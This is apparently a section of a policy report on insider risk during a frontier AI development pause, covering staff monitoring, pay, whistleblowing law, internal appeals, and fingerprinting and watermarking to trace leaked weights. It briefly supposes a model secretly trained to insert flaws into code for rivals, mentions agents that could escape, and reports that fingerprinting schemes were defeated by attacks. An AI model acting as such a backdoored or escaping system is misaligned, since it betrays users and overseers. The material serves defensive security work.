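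Thiel and colleagues think people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct. In their studies, monitored people were more likely to say that whoever oversaw the surveillance was responsible for how they behaved. They cheated less if they felt fairly treated. The researchers tested this by varying how respectful the administrator was and whether participants received the cash they had been promised.

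The best evidence on the other side comes from restaurants. In *Cleaning House* (2013), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 restaurants that installed software to report suspicious transactions by individual waiters. The installation dates depended on the supplier's travel schedule, so they had little to do with how much theft each restaurant had. Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant, and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour, although known thieves were also more likely to leave.

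*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 11 groups of workers, 2,815 people in all, and found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or breaking company rules. That accounts for less than 1% of the variation in such behaviour between people. Workers reported the behaviour themselves or described their colleagues', and nearly all the studies took place in ordinary workplaces, where misconduct can lead to monitoring as easily as the reverse. Monitoring was also linked to slightly more stress and slightly less job satisfaction, but not to performance.

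These results conflict less than they seem to. The restaurant software flagged a few specific offences and identified who committed them, while participants in the experiment knew only that someone was watching. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a particular kind of misconduct when punishment follows quickly. Logs of who uses the weights resemble the restaurant software, whereas recording everything staff type is closer to general surveillance.

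If monitoring prevents a share s of attempted leaks but resentment multiplies the number of attempts by m, the risk is multiplied by (1 − s) × m. Suppose that logging access to the weights prevents half of all attempts, while resentment raises the number of attempts by a fifth. The risk still falls by 40%. If recording keystrokes then prevents 5% of the remaining attempts, a further rise in attempts of just over 5% would cancel that extra gain. These numbers are invented, but a developer should expect the first layer of monitoring to prevent far more leaks than the last.

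How the developer introduces monitoring matters too. Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had more positive attitudes to employers that monitored more openly and less invasively. The developer should tell staff what the logs contain, who reads them and when they are deleted, but does not need to tell them exactly which patterns trigger an alert.

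### Meta's staff-tracking programme

In April 2026 Meta told staff it would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. At first nobody could opt out. Staff feared the system would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some thought they were helping to train their own replacements, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

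By early June more than 1,500 Meta workers had signed a petition against the company's tracking of their keystrokes. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, as Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. The petition eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures.

Then a Meta engineer found that people across the company could see the data. Jacobs reports in *Meta hits pause on AI training project* that it included private conversations and information about staff performance. Meta suspended the programme and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. One employee accepted that there was no evidence of malicious access, but was furious that Meta had not locked down the data as promised. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated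 that taking part would be optional if it returned.

Meta was collecting training data, not looking for leakers, and nobody has linked the programme to a theft. But a security team could easily make the same mistakes during a pause. Keystroke recordings may contain passwords, so anyone who can read them may gain a new way to reach the weights. The developer should preferably not record keystrokes at all, and should protect any recordings it does make as carefully as the weights. It should also promise not to use security logs for performance reviews or AI training, because staff who accept monitoring for one purpose may feel deceived if the company uses it for another.

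### Keeping pay and shares whole

No study has tested pay measures during an AI pause, so a developer must choose among them mostly by reasoning about incentives. The nearest evidence comes from shops, where the researchers Chen and Sandino found less theft when pay was higher, though the savings might not cover the cost of the raise, according to Brightmine's *Higher Wages Could Mean Lower Employee Theft, Study Says*. Higher pay may also reduce theft by attracting more honest applicants, which would not help with staff the developer already has.

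The obvious first step is to keep salaries and vesting schedules unchanged. Compensating employees for a fall in the share price is much more expensive. If the price fell from $150 to $120, as in the earlier example, someone with 10,000 options would lose $300,000, and compensating 70 such people would cost $21 million. The developer could limit the cost by compensating only people with access to the weights, but that would reward them for keeping that access and annoy everyone else. Extending the deadline for exercising options is cheaper and gives the share price time to recover.

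Bonuses that depend on releasing the model need to change because they give people a financial reason to want the pause to end. A bonus for passing safety tests has a similar flaw if the people who earn it also run the tests. A fixed payment for the duration of the pause avoids both problems.

Letting staff sell some shares relieves anyone who was counting on the money. This matters more when a company is about to list on a stock exchange, as Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to do in August. But an employee who has sold everything would not lose money if a leak lowered the share price, so a developer can cap sales at part of each person's holding. The developer also has to tell buyers about the pause, and should warn staff that they may regret selling if the price recovers.

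A retention bonus pays people to stay until a set date. It suits staff whose knowledge the developer needs to make the model safe, but it also keeps people who would otherwise leave. Prosecutors allege that the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI had said he would stay until his stock vested. The developer should therefore decide who gets a bonus separately from who keeps access, and anyone who gives up access should still get their bonus.

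The developer can also pay people who resign to wait a few months before joining a rival. They lose access at once, and what they know about training methods becomes less useful while they wait. Six months at a base salary of $385,000 would cost $192,500, which is little compared with the value of the secrets. However, these payments do nothing about files they have already taken. The arrangement may also have to be voluntary, since California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce noncompete agreements.

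### Moving people to safety work

When a training run stops, the people working on it need something else to do. Safety work uses many of the same skills and may shorten the pause. But a researcher who has spent years making models more capable may see a transfer to safety work as a demotion, particularly if the developer has not said when the old project might restart.

Several senior people left OpenAI earlier in 2026 after it moved staff and computing power from long-term research to ChatGPT, American Bazaar wrote, citing the Financial Times. One was Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, whose requests for more resources the company had repeatedly refused. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term research, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). A move to safety work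 might be easier to accept than losing resources to a commercial product, but the people moved would still be giving up projects they had chosen.

A developer can reduce the resentment by offering several projects and keeping each person's rank and pay. It should also check which projects need direct access to the weights, because moving 50 researchers to those projects would reverse much of any cut to the access list. Many of them could instead design tests, fix software vulnerabilities the model has found, or study the model through a restricted server.

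### Did OpenAI's pause drive people away?

Little public evidence suggests that OpenAI's two-week halt led staff to leave. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced the halt, Axios listed four recent departures: the head of ethics, the head of safety systems, the company's chief futurist, and a former leader of AI safety teams. These four are not obvious opponents of a pause, and Axios did not say why they left.

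Andrew Freedman's claim that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without the pause is plausible. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, had said that researchers inside the AI companies had "a lot of real concern" because the problem was more widespread than they had first thought (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). But both men were outsiders, and nobody can know how many researchers would have resigned without the pause. Safety staff had also been leaving OpenAI long before the pause. In Fortune (2024), former employee Daniel Kokotajlo described how resignations had depleted the group working on the dangers of highly advanced AI.

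A developer can get better data than this by comparing resignation rates before, during and after a pause, with separate figures for people who have access to the weights, and by asking those who leave whether the pause influenced them. It should expect both supporters and opponents of the pause to leave.

### When someone resigns

People who are leaving have less to lose from a breach. CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that studies insider threats, has collected hundreds of cases from American courts. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) report in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* that in 48 cases of stolen intellectual property, over half of the insiders took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving.

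They also estimated how far back an employer should look. Only 26 cases had suitable dates, so they fitted a curve to the time between each person's last theft and departure. On that curve, the chance that the last theft fell within the final d days is:

1 − (1 − 0.0205)^d

This gives about 46% for 30 days, 70% for 60 days and 93% for 130 days. The curve fitted the actual dates poorly, and Moore and colleagues call the results preliminary.

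The figures cover only employees who stole material and whose employers discovered the theft after they had left. They therefore show when these people took the material, but not how many departing employees steal. Joshua Schulte copied the CIA's archive in April 2016 and resigned in November, so a review of his last 60 days would have missed the theft.

A larger problem for model weights is that Moore and colleagues assume most of the harm comes after the thief leaves. That makes sense when someone takes designs to a new employer, but a person can publish weights on the day they copy them. A developer should therefore end access to the weights as soon as someone resigns, or just before telling them of a dismissal, and let people working out their notice keep email and ordinary tasks. If it does this to everyone who leaves, including admired colleagues, nobody needs to take it as an accusation.

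Ending a person's access has to cover shared passwords, automated jobs and accounts at partner firms as well as their own login. Dawn Cappelli of CERT told SecurityWeek that most malicious insiders prepare before they leave and act afterwards, typically within 30 days of resigning.

The developer should then review the person's past use of the weights. Someone who gives two weeks' notice has already worked 46 of their last 60 days, so the developer must already have logs for most of the period under review. Moore and colleagues recommend that human resources staff tell the security team about each resignation, and that the security team ask the people responsible for the material whether any unusual activity made sense.

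Most of the people such a review flags will be innocent. Suppose one leaver in 200 has taken something, and the review flags 90% of thieves and 5% of everyone else. Out of 200 leavers, it would flag about 11, of whom 10 had taken nothing. The exit interview should therefore begin by asking about the flagged activity, which often has an ordinary explanation. The interviewer can also collect devices, ask the person to confirm in writing that they have kept no confidential files, and remind them what they may and may not discuss.

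An exit interview is also a chance to learn how the pause is going. Someone with a new job can be franker than a colleague who needs a promotion, especially if the interviewer is not their manager. It is useful to ask why they left, which rules people find pointless, and whether they think people who object are listened to.

### Signs that morale measures are failing

Loud disagreement is a poor warning sign of a leak. Like OpenAI's staff in 2023, Meta's petitioners stated their demands openly, and they won a concession. It is more worrying when open objections stop but anonymous surveys show as much opposition as before. Resignations may also be a warning sign, since at the plants Greenberg studied they rose most where theft did. A developer should look for clusters of resignations among staff with access to the weights, and for signs that staff no longer take the controls seriously, such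 as shared accounts, private copies or approvals that take only a few seconds.

When these problems affect a whole team, something about the pause is probably causing them, and investigating individuals will make them worse. Managers can ask what changed and fix what they can, perhaps by speeding up approvals, restarting a harmless project or correcting a mistake in someone's pay. If the cause is a loss they cannot repair, they should say so.

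People who go on to steal intellectual property tend to show concerning behaviour first, as on the critical path, according to researchers quoted in SecurityWeek, but nobody has done controlled research on how they differ from people who only think about stealing. Discontent alone is therefore a reason for a manager to talk to someone, but the security team has reason to act at once if anyone makes an unexplained attempt to reach the weights, whatever that person thinks of the pause. Managers and security staff can check their response by asking whether they would treat a supporter of the pause the same way for the same conduct.

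Staff may not believe that the company makes this distinction. When OpenAI dismissed the two safety researchers and the programme manager in October 2026, it alleged a "breach of trust" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). They had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and they published a letter disputing the company's account (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They said their dismissal might have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

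Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and many OpenAI employees probably cannot either. Employees who believe the three may now keep their objections to themselves, including objections to a pause. A developer can limit this damage by writing rules in advance for what staff may share and with whom, and by having someone outside the dissenter's management chain decide whether the dissenter broke those rules. If it dismisses someone, it should tell the remaining staff which rule the person broke, in as much detail as the law allows.

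## Giving dissenters a lawful route: whistleblowing compared with leaking weights

An employee who thinks a pause is wrong, or that executives are lying about the reasons for it, may want to tell someone outside the management chain, and can do so without handing over the model. Whistleblowing means disclosing information about wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. It differs from leaking weights in nearly every way that matters ethically or legally.

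### What each act gives away

| | Whistleblowing | Leaking weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the person discloses | Information, such as a test report or an account of a meeting | A working capability |
| Who receives it | Someone the person chooses, such as a regulator, lawyer, director or journalist | Everyone, if the leak is public; otherwise one recipient and anyone who later gets a copy from them |
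| Can the person limit it to what is needed? | Yes, by leaving out names, methods and technical details | No |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly; nobody can recall a published document, but people can correct a false claim | No |
| Who bears the risk? | Mainly the whistleblower and the people accused | Mainly members of the public, who had no say |

A whistleblower can release some documents and withhold others. When Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to newspapers in 1971, he withheld four volumes about peace negotiations to avoid disrupting the talks. A leaker cannot divide weights this way, because the same billions of numbers produce a model's dangerous abilities and its harmless ones. Weights also contain no record of who decided what, or why, so publishing them would not show that a manager had lied. It might show that a model can break into computers, but the developer has usually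 announced that already.

Some documents are also dangerous to leak. A test report may describe an unfixed software flaw, and a description of a training method could help competitors for years. But a whistleblower can usually leave out such details and still make the accusation.

### Conditions for justified disclosure

In an influential account, *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), the philosopher Sissela Bok describes whistleblowing as a mixture of dissent, disloyalty and accusation, each of which brings its own duties. Dissenters should get their facts right and weigh the public benefit of speaking against the harm. Because they are breaking a loyalty to colleagues, they should try internal routes first, unless there is no time or the wrongdoers control those routes. Because they are accusing particular people, they should treat those people fairly, examine their own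 motives and, where possible, make the accusation under their own name.

An employee who reports a falsified safety test can meet all these conditions. An employee who leaks weights because they think a pause is too cautious has nobody to accuse, since an honest misjudgement of risk is not wrongdoing. They would also probably act anonymously, and the leak would expose the public to a danger that a complaint would not.

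In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Candice Delmas considers people who unlawfully disclose state secrets, which is harder to justify than lawful whistleblowing. She calls this "political vigilantism" because the person takes over a decision about secrecy that belongs to the state, but she thinks it can be justified if the person keeps the disclosure within suitable limits and reveals something the public ought to know and debate. An AI company lacks a government's democratic authority, so an insider may owe its secrets less respect. But publishing weights does not help the public debate whether to release the model, because the leaker has already made that decision for them.

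### A pause that hides an abuse of power

The hardest test of these conditions is an insider who believes that a pause is a cover for misuse. Suppose executives have announced that a model is too dangerous for anyone else to use, but are secretly using it to break into competitors' systems or to help a politician stay in office, and the directors know but do nothing. The insider may conclude, as Theodore Hall did about the atomic bomb, that sharing the secret is the only way to end the monopoly.

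Bok's conditions would support disclosure here, since the wrong is serious and the internal routes are useless. But the evidence of the wrongdoing is in usage logs, messages and payments, so exposing it doesn't require releasing the weights. If the insider published the weights instead, the executives would still have their copy and more chips than almost anyone else, and criminals would have the model too. The executives could also present themselves as the victims of a theft.

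In one version of this case, the weights themselves are evidence. Someone might have trained the model to secretly serve the executives, for example by inserting flaws into code it writes for rivals. An investigator would need to test the model to prove this, but could do so on the developer's premises, under a court order if necessary.

An insider may fear that the executives will destroy or alter the model first. With a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a file, an investigator could check whether the file the company later produced was the original. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can rebuild the model from the hash. A developer could give an outside auditor the hash of every withheld model when a pause begins, so that no employee would need to copy anything to preserve evidence.

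Neither philosopher's conditions rule out every leak, since regulators, courts and the press might all be compromised or too slow. But the insider would have to be right about several things at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the abuse is real, a 20% chance that every other route would then fail, and a 30% chance that publishing the weights would then stop the abuse. The leak would achieve its purpose only 3% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3), but it would make a dangerous model public every time. These numbers are invented, but real estimates would be just as uncertain, and because of the unilateralist's curse, the colleague with the highest estimate is likely to be the one who acts.

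### Telling outsiders without giving them the model

A regulator needs a clear account, supporting documents and directions to the relevant records, and can then use its own powers to demand more. In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited workers at AI companies and anyone else with relevant inside knowledge to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

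A court can order a company to preserve evidence and let experts examine secret material under seal. But it needs a legal claim to act on, and it may take longer than a pause as short as OpenAI's.

An outside auditor may be the best judge of whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims, because an auditor can test it on the developer's own systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed that month to giving outside evaluators access from inside the company. California also passed laws for certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors. But an auditor invited by the developer can see only what the developer allows.

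Journalists can act when officials do not, and they can check a story with several people while leaving out dangerous details. The New York Times did not need a model's weights to report, on 29 September, that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely and that executives had set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases.

An employee can also resign and say why. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic in early September and wrote on X that they were "gambling with our lives". His post went viral, and within days Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Lau and colleagues describe the essay as following the post, which doesn't prove that Coxon changed Amodei's mind. An opponent of a pause could argue the opposite just as publicly without taking any files.

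### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven of them gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

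Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had refused, when he left OpenAI, to promise never to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The signers wanted companies to provide an anonymous route to directors, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff speak publicly about risks. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets. Their letter therefore supports much wider freedom to warn, but not publishing weights.

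### Whistleblower law in late 2026

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents | A serious danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues who can investigate |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
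| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Suspected lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation | Breaches of the AI Act, since 2 August 2026 | The company, the authorities and, under strict conditions, the public |
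| US trade-secret immunity | Any individual | Suspected lawbreaking | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI employees; one version adds contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | People inside the company and the government |

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, is the only law in the table that was written specifically for AI workers and is already in force. It sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

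According to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments removed contractors, board members and most employees from the bill's protection. A lobbyist who co-sponsored the bill attributed the changes to AI companies' fears for their trade secrets. The article's comparison table is too harsh in classing the law as offering no protection before harm occurs, because the text published by FindLaw covers an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a danger now.

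Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear which employees the law protects. They might include anyone who works on information security, since the law counts theft of weights that leads to harm as a critical safety incident. Staff who guard a withheld model may therefore be better protected than they realise if they report poor security. But the law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even in an emergency, and the maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation. A lawsuit by the employee is more likely to deter the company. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must give clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

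New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amended act, lists no whistleblower protection. New York will rely on its general whistleblower law instead, which is broader than California's in that it can cover a danger to even one person.

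The EU directive goes furthest in protecting public disclosure. It can cover someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But the person must have reasonable grounds to think the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach, and publishing weights would rarely meet that test. The directive also works through each member state's law, so it may do little for an engineer in San Francisco. And the AI Act exempts much research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a complaint about a withheld model might fall outside it.

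The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate suspected lawbreaking. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a system to get the material or stop an employer from dismissing the person. It does not cover someone who posts weights online, because a public post is not a disclosure in confidence.

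Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The act would let staff report a serious danger without first finding a law the company had broken. Sayidali and colleagues point out that current law might not have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand that OpenAI's agents could escape. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the act in mid-October.

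Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) criticizes American law for punishing workers who report to the wrong audience. The criticism is fair for warnings, since a true warning is useful whether an attorney general or a reporter hears it first. It does not apply to leaking weights, which are dangerous if they reach someone who would misuse them, whatever the leaker intended.

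### Protection for people who think a developer is too cautious

None of these laws protects someone merely for believing that a developer should release a model. The legislators behind the state laws were worried about developers moving too fast. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to agree on a slower pace that outsiders could verify.

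An opponent of a pause may still have a protected complaint if the pause is dishonest or illegal. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which should include exaggerating a danger to hide a commercial motive. Any employee in California who reasonably suspects a violation can report it to the government. But the ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith, so it does not help an employee whose company is sincere but too cautious.

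Competition law is another possible ground for whistleblowing. In September 2026, four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. An employee with reasonable cause to suspect such a violation could report it to the authorities under California's general whistleblower law. It would be much harder to describe one developer's decision to hold back its own model as a conspiracy.

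An employee in New York might also argue that withholding a model endangers public health, perhaps because hospitals need it to find flaws in their systems. This would require a very broad reading of the law, since a lost benefit is hard to present as a specific danger. Most employees who simply disagree with a pause therefore depend on their employer's tolerance, because American companies can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid.

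### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

Employees also judge an approved route by what happens to people who use it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI fired the three between about Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October, though neither side has published the exact day. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. In their letter of 8 October, the three wrote that OpenAI had fired them "last week", and the company used the same phrase the next day, according to CBS News. Some coverage makes the dismissals look as if they happened on 9 October because OpenAI publicly defended them that day.

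OpenAI was in another pause that week. It had stopped training its most capable models on 25 September, and on the 28th it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns. No public information connects the dismissals with that pause.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. According to Constantin, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that some of the details the three allegedly gave to outside testers were about how OpenAI's systems are built. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. If staff did share design secrets without permission, a developer would have good reason to act, even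 if the recipient was a safety organisation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give a different account of each case:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face break-in. The letter describes him as trying to follow policies that the company was still writing. He later said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.
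- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

The three also deny giving The Information details about Astra for an article on how hard OpenAI's newest models are to monitor.

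Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have acted in good faith and still shared something that a policy forbade, particularly if the policy was new. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the three have an interest in defending their reputations.

SB 53 would not necessarily have helped them, because it does not list independent evaluators among its recipients. A researcher who takes a concern to an evaluator therefore relies on the employer's permission. Even when a developer has invited auditors in, its staff may be unsure what they are allowed to tell the auditors.

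Wang warned colleagues who raise concerns that "you could be next, without being told why". Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff believe this, but they can compare it with earlier cases. In 2024 the company dismissed two other safety researchers over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported. In January 2026 it fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, though it denied any connection. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

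All three wanted more caution, so opponents of a pause may feel little sympathy for them. But they could reasonably conclude that if people hired to work on safety can lose their jobs over approved contact with outsiders, someone who challenges a safety decision is at least as much at risk. Most who conclude this will probably keep quiet, but a few may decide that leaking anonymously is safer than objecting under their own names, and a developer has to prevent that.

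### An internal appeal against a pause

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel through which certain employees can report dangers anonymously. Whoever files a report gets a monthly update, and directors and officers see the reports and responses every quarter, except for cases in which they are accused. A developer could open the same channel to complaints that a pause is too broad, too long or based on weak evidence.

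It would have to work faster, because in a pause as short as the one on Astra, the first monthly update might arrive after the model's release. A developer could promise to acknowledge an appeal within a day and answer it in writing within ten working days.

A small panel could hear the appeals. Like the original reviewers, its members should have no bonus at stake. They should not report to the executives who ordered the pause, and at least one should come from outside the company. The panel needs to see the full test results and should be able to order a new test, exempt a harmless project or bring forward a review. It could also recommend ending the pause, but the developer should still make the release decision through its usual process, because nobody can undo a release.

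If the panel rejects an appeal, the person should be able to take it to the board and then to an independent evaluator, who can test the disputed claim on the developer's systems. Contractors should have the same right, because they may have access to the model but no manager who will listen.

Anonymity will be difficult to preserve. If only 30 people can reach the weights, a detailed objection may reveal who wrote it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the author. An outside ombudsman could receive the appeal, remove identifying details and pass questions back. No one should lose access just for appealing, since two-person approval and limits on outgoing data apply to both supporters and opponents.

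No developer has published evidence that an appeal of this kind prevents leaks, and an employee with a strong moral conviction may treat a rejection as proof that the process is rigged. But an employee waiting for an answer has a reason not to act yet, and a good answer may change their mind. Each written decision should therefore name the people or organisations the employee may approach next and explain what the employee may show them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for similar rules on working with outside safety groups, so that "no one has to guess" where the limits are.

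## Detecting a leak and responding to it

If every earlier safeguard fails, a developer may first hear of a leak from a stranger's online post. It must quickly check whether the files contain its model, because that determines what it does in the next few hours. Working out who leaked them takes longer and needs different evidence.

### Proving whose model it is

The developer can easily recognise an exact copy by comparing the file's hash with the hashes of its own copies. A match also shows which snapshot or quantised version leaked. An altered copy has a different hash, so to recognise it the developer needs a fingerprint, a measurable feature of the model that survives changes to the weights.

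*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to fingerprint a model from its weights alone. Each layer contains tables of weights that stretch their inputs by different amounts in different directions. The method summarises the spread of these amounts, called singular values, at different depths of the model and compares the result with the original model's. In tests it clearly separated related models from unrelated ones, even after quantisation, pruning (deleting parts of a model) and further training to follow instructions. The developer doesn't have to add anything to the model beforehand, so the method works on models that are already trained.

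A leaked model may also turn up behind a website, where the developer can send it questions but cannot see its weights. To identify it there, the developer can train the model in advance to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. Fingerprints that developers add can be fairly durable. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), they survived quantisation, and most survived further training on public datasets.

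Ordinary training is a milder test than a deliberate attack, though. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* and defeated all of them while keeping the models useful. A match is therefore good evidence that a model is the developer's, but a missing fingerprint does not rule that out.

None of this identifies the leaker, because all copies of a model normally share the same fingerprint.

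### Tracing the copy that leaked

To trace a leak, a developer has to give each recipient a slightly different copy. *EmbTracker* (2026) does this by giving each one a different secret trigger, which the developer can later try on a suspect model. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, published a more elaborate method, PPMoE, in November. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. The watermark is a hidden pattern in the router's choices:

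1. The developer assigns each recipient a code with 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols. This allows about 4.3 billion different codes.
2. For each position, it chooses a secret trigger that nobody is likely to type by accident, and reserves four experts that the model seldom uses, one for each symbol.
3. It trains 64 adapters, which are small sets of changes to the weights, one for each symbol at each position. When the trigger appears, the adapter steers the router to the reserved expert. Otherwise it should have almost no effect.
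4. For each recipient, the developer adds the 16 adapters that spell out that recipient's code. This takes a few seconds and needs no further training.
5. When a suspect copy appears, the developer enters each trigger, records which experts the router selects and looks up the resulting code. It can also compare the suspect weights with the unmarked original to work out which adapters they contain.

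Liu and colleagues tested 50 marked copies of each of five models. They read every symbol correctly and identified the right recipient every time in pools of up to 10,000. With access only to the text a model produced, they recovered 234 of 240 complete codes.

The marks also survived most changes to the weights. After 300 steps of further training, the router's choices still revealed at least 98% of the symbols. Comparing the weights recovered the full codes from copies quantised to 3 bits, and from 2-bit copies made with two of the three quantisation methods. Reading the marks from outputs alone was less reliable, but still recovered at least 84% of the symbols from 4-bit copies.

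These results are impressive, but 300 steps of two examples each is very light training. The largest model had about 30 billion weights, far fewer than a leading developer's best model is likely to have. Marking also reduced the models' accuracy, to 96.9% of the original on average, and one model's score on a coding test fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. A safety team that tests a marked copy could therefore slightly underestimate what the original can do.

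PPMoE can also trace a leak by several recipients acting together, and a short access list helps it do so. With 100 recipients, it identified everyone in groups of up to 20, but with 10,000, it did so only in groups of up to five.

Liu and colleagues designed the method for customers, who never see the unmarked original. The greater difficulty during a pause is that some insiders can reach the original, and a leak of that copy would carry no mark. The developer should therefore mark the working copies on its own servers and lock the original away. Someone who cannot copy the weights should keep the codes and triggers, since anyone who also had the weights could frame a colleague.

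### From a copy to a person

A watermark identifies which copy of the weights leaked, but several people may have access to that copy. If 20 staff can copy weights from the same server, the watermark is the same whichever of them took the weights. A thief may also have used someone else's account.

Access logs can narrow the search for the leaker. Suppose the leaked files match a snapshot that the developer saved on 3 June, and they appeared online on 20 June. The leaker must have copied them between those dates, and the logs may show that only six of the 30 people with access opened the snapshot then. Investigators can then check whether each of the six had a good reason to open it, whether the amount of outgoing data was unusual and whether someone else could have used that person's account.

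Questioning only those who objected to the pause would punish open dissent and could miss the leaker. If five of the 30 had objected, and each was three times as likely to leak as each of the other 25, the chance that the leaker was one of the five would be 15 ÷ (15 + 25), or 37.5%. The leaker would more probably be someone who had said nothing.

### The first hours

The developer has to confirm that the leaked files are genuine, and part of the leak may be enough to do that. In November, burner22 posted one of 772 supposed pieces of an unreleased Anthropic model. Outsiders could only guess whether it was real, but Anthropic could have compared it with its own files.

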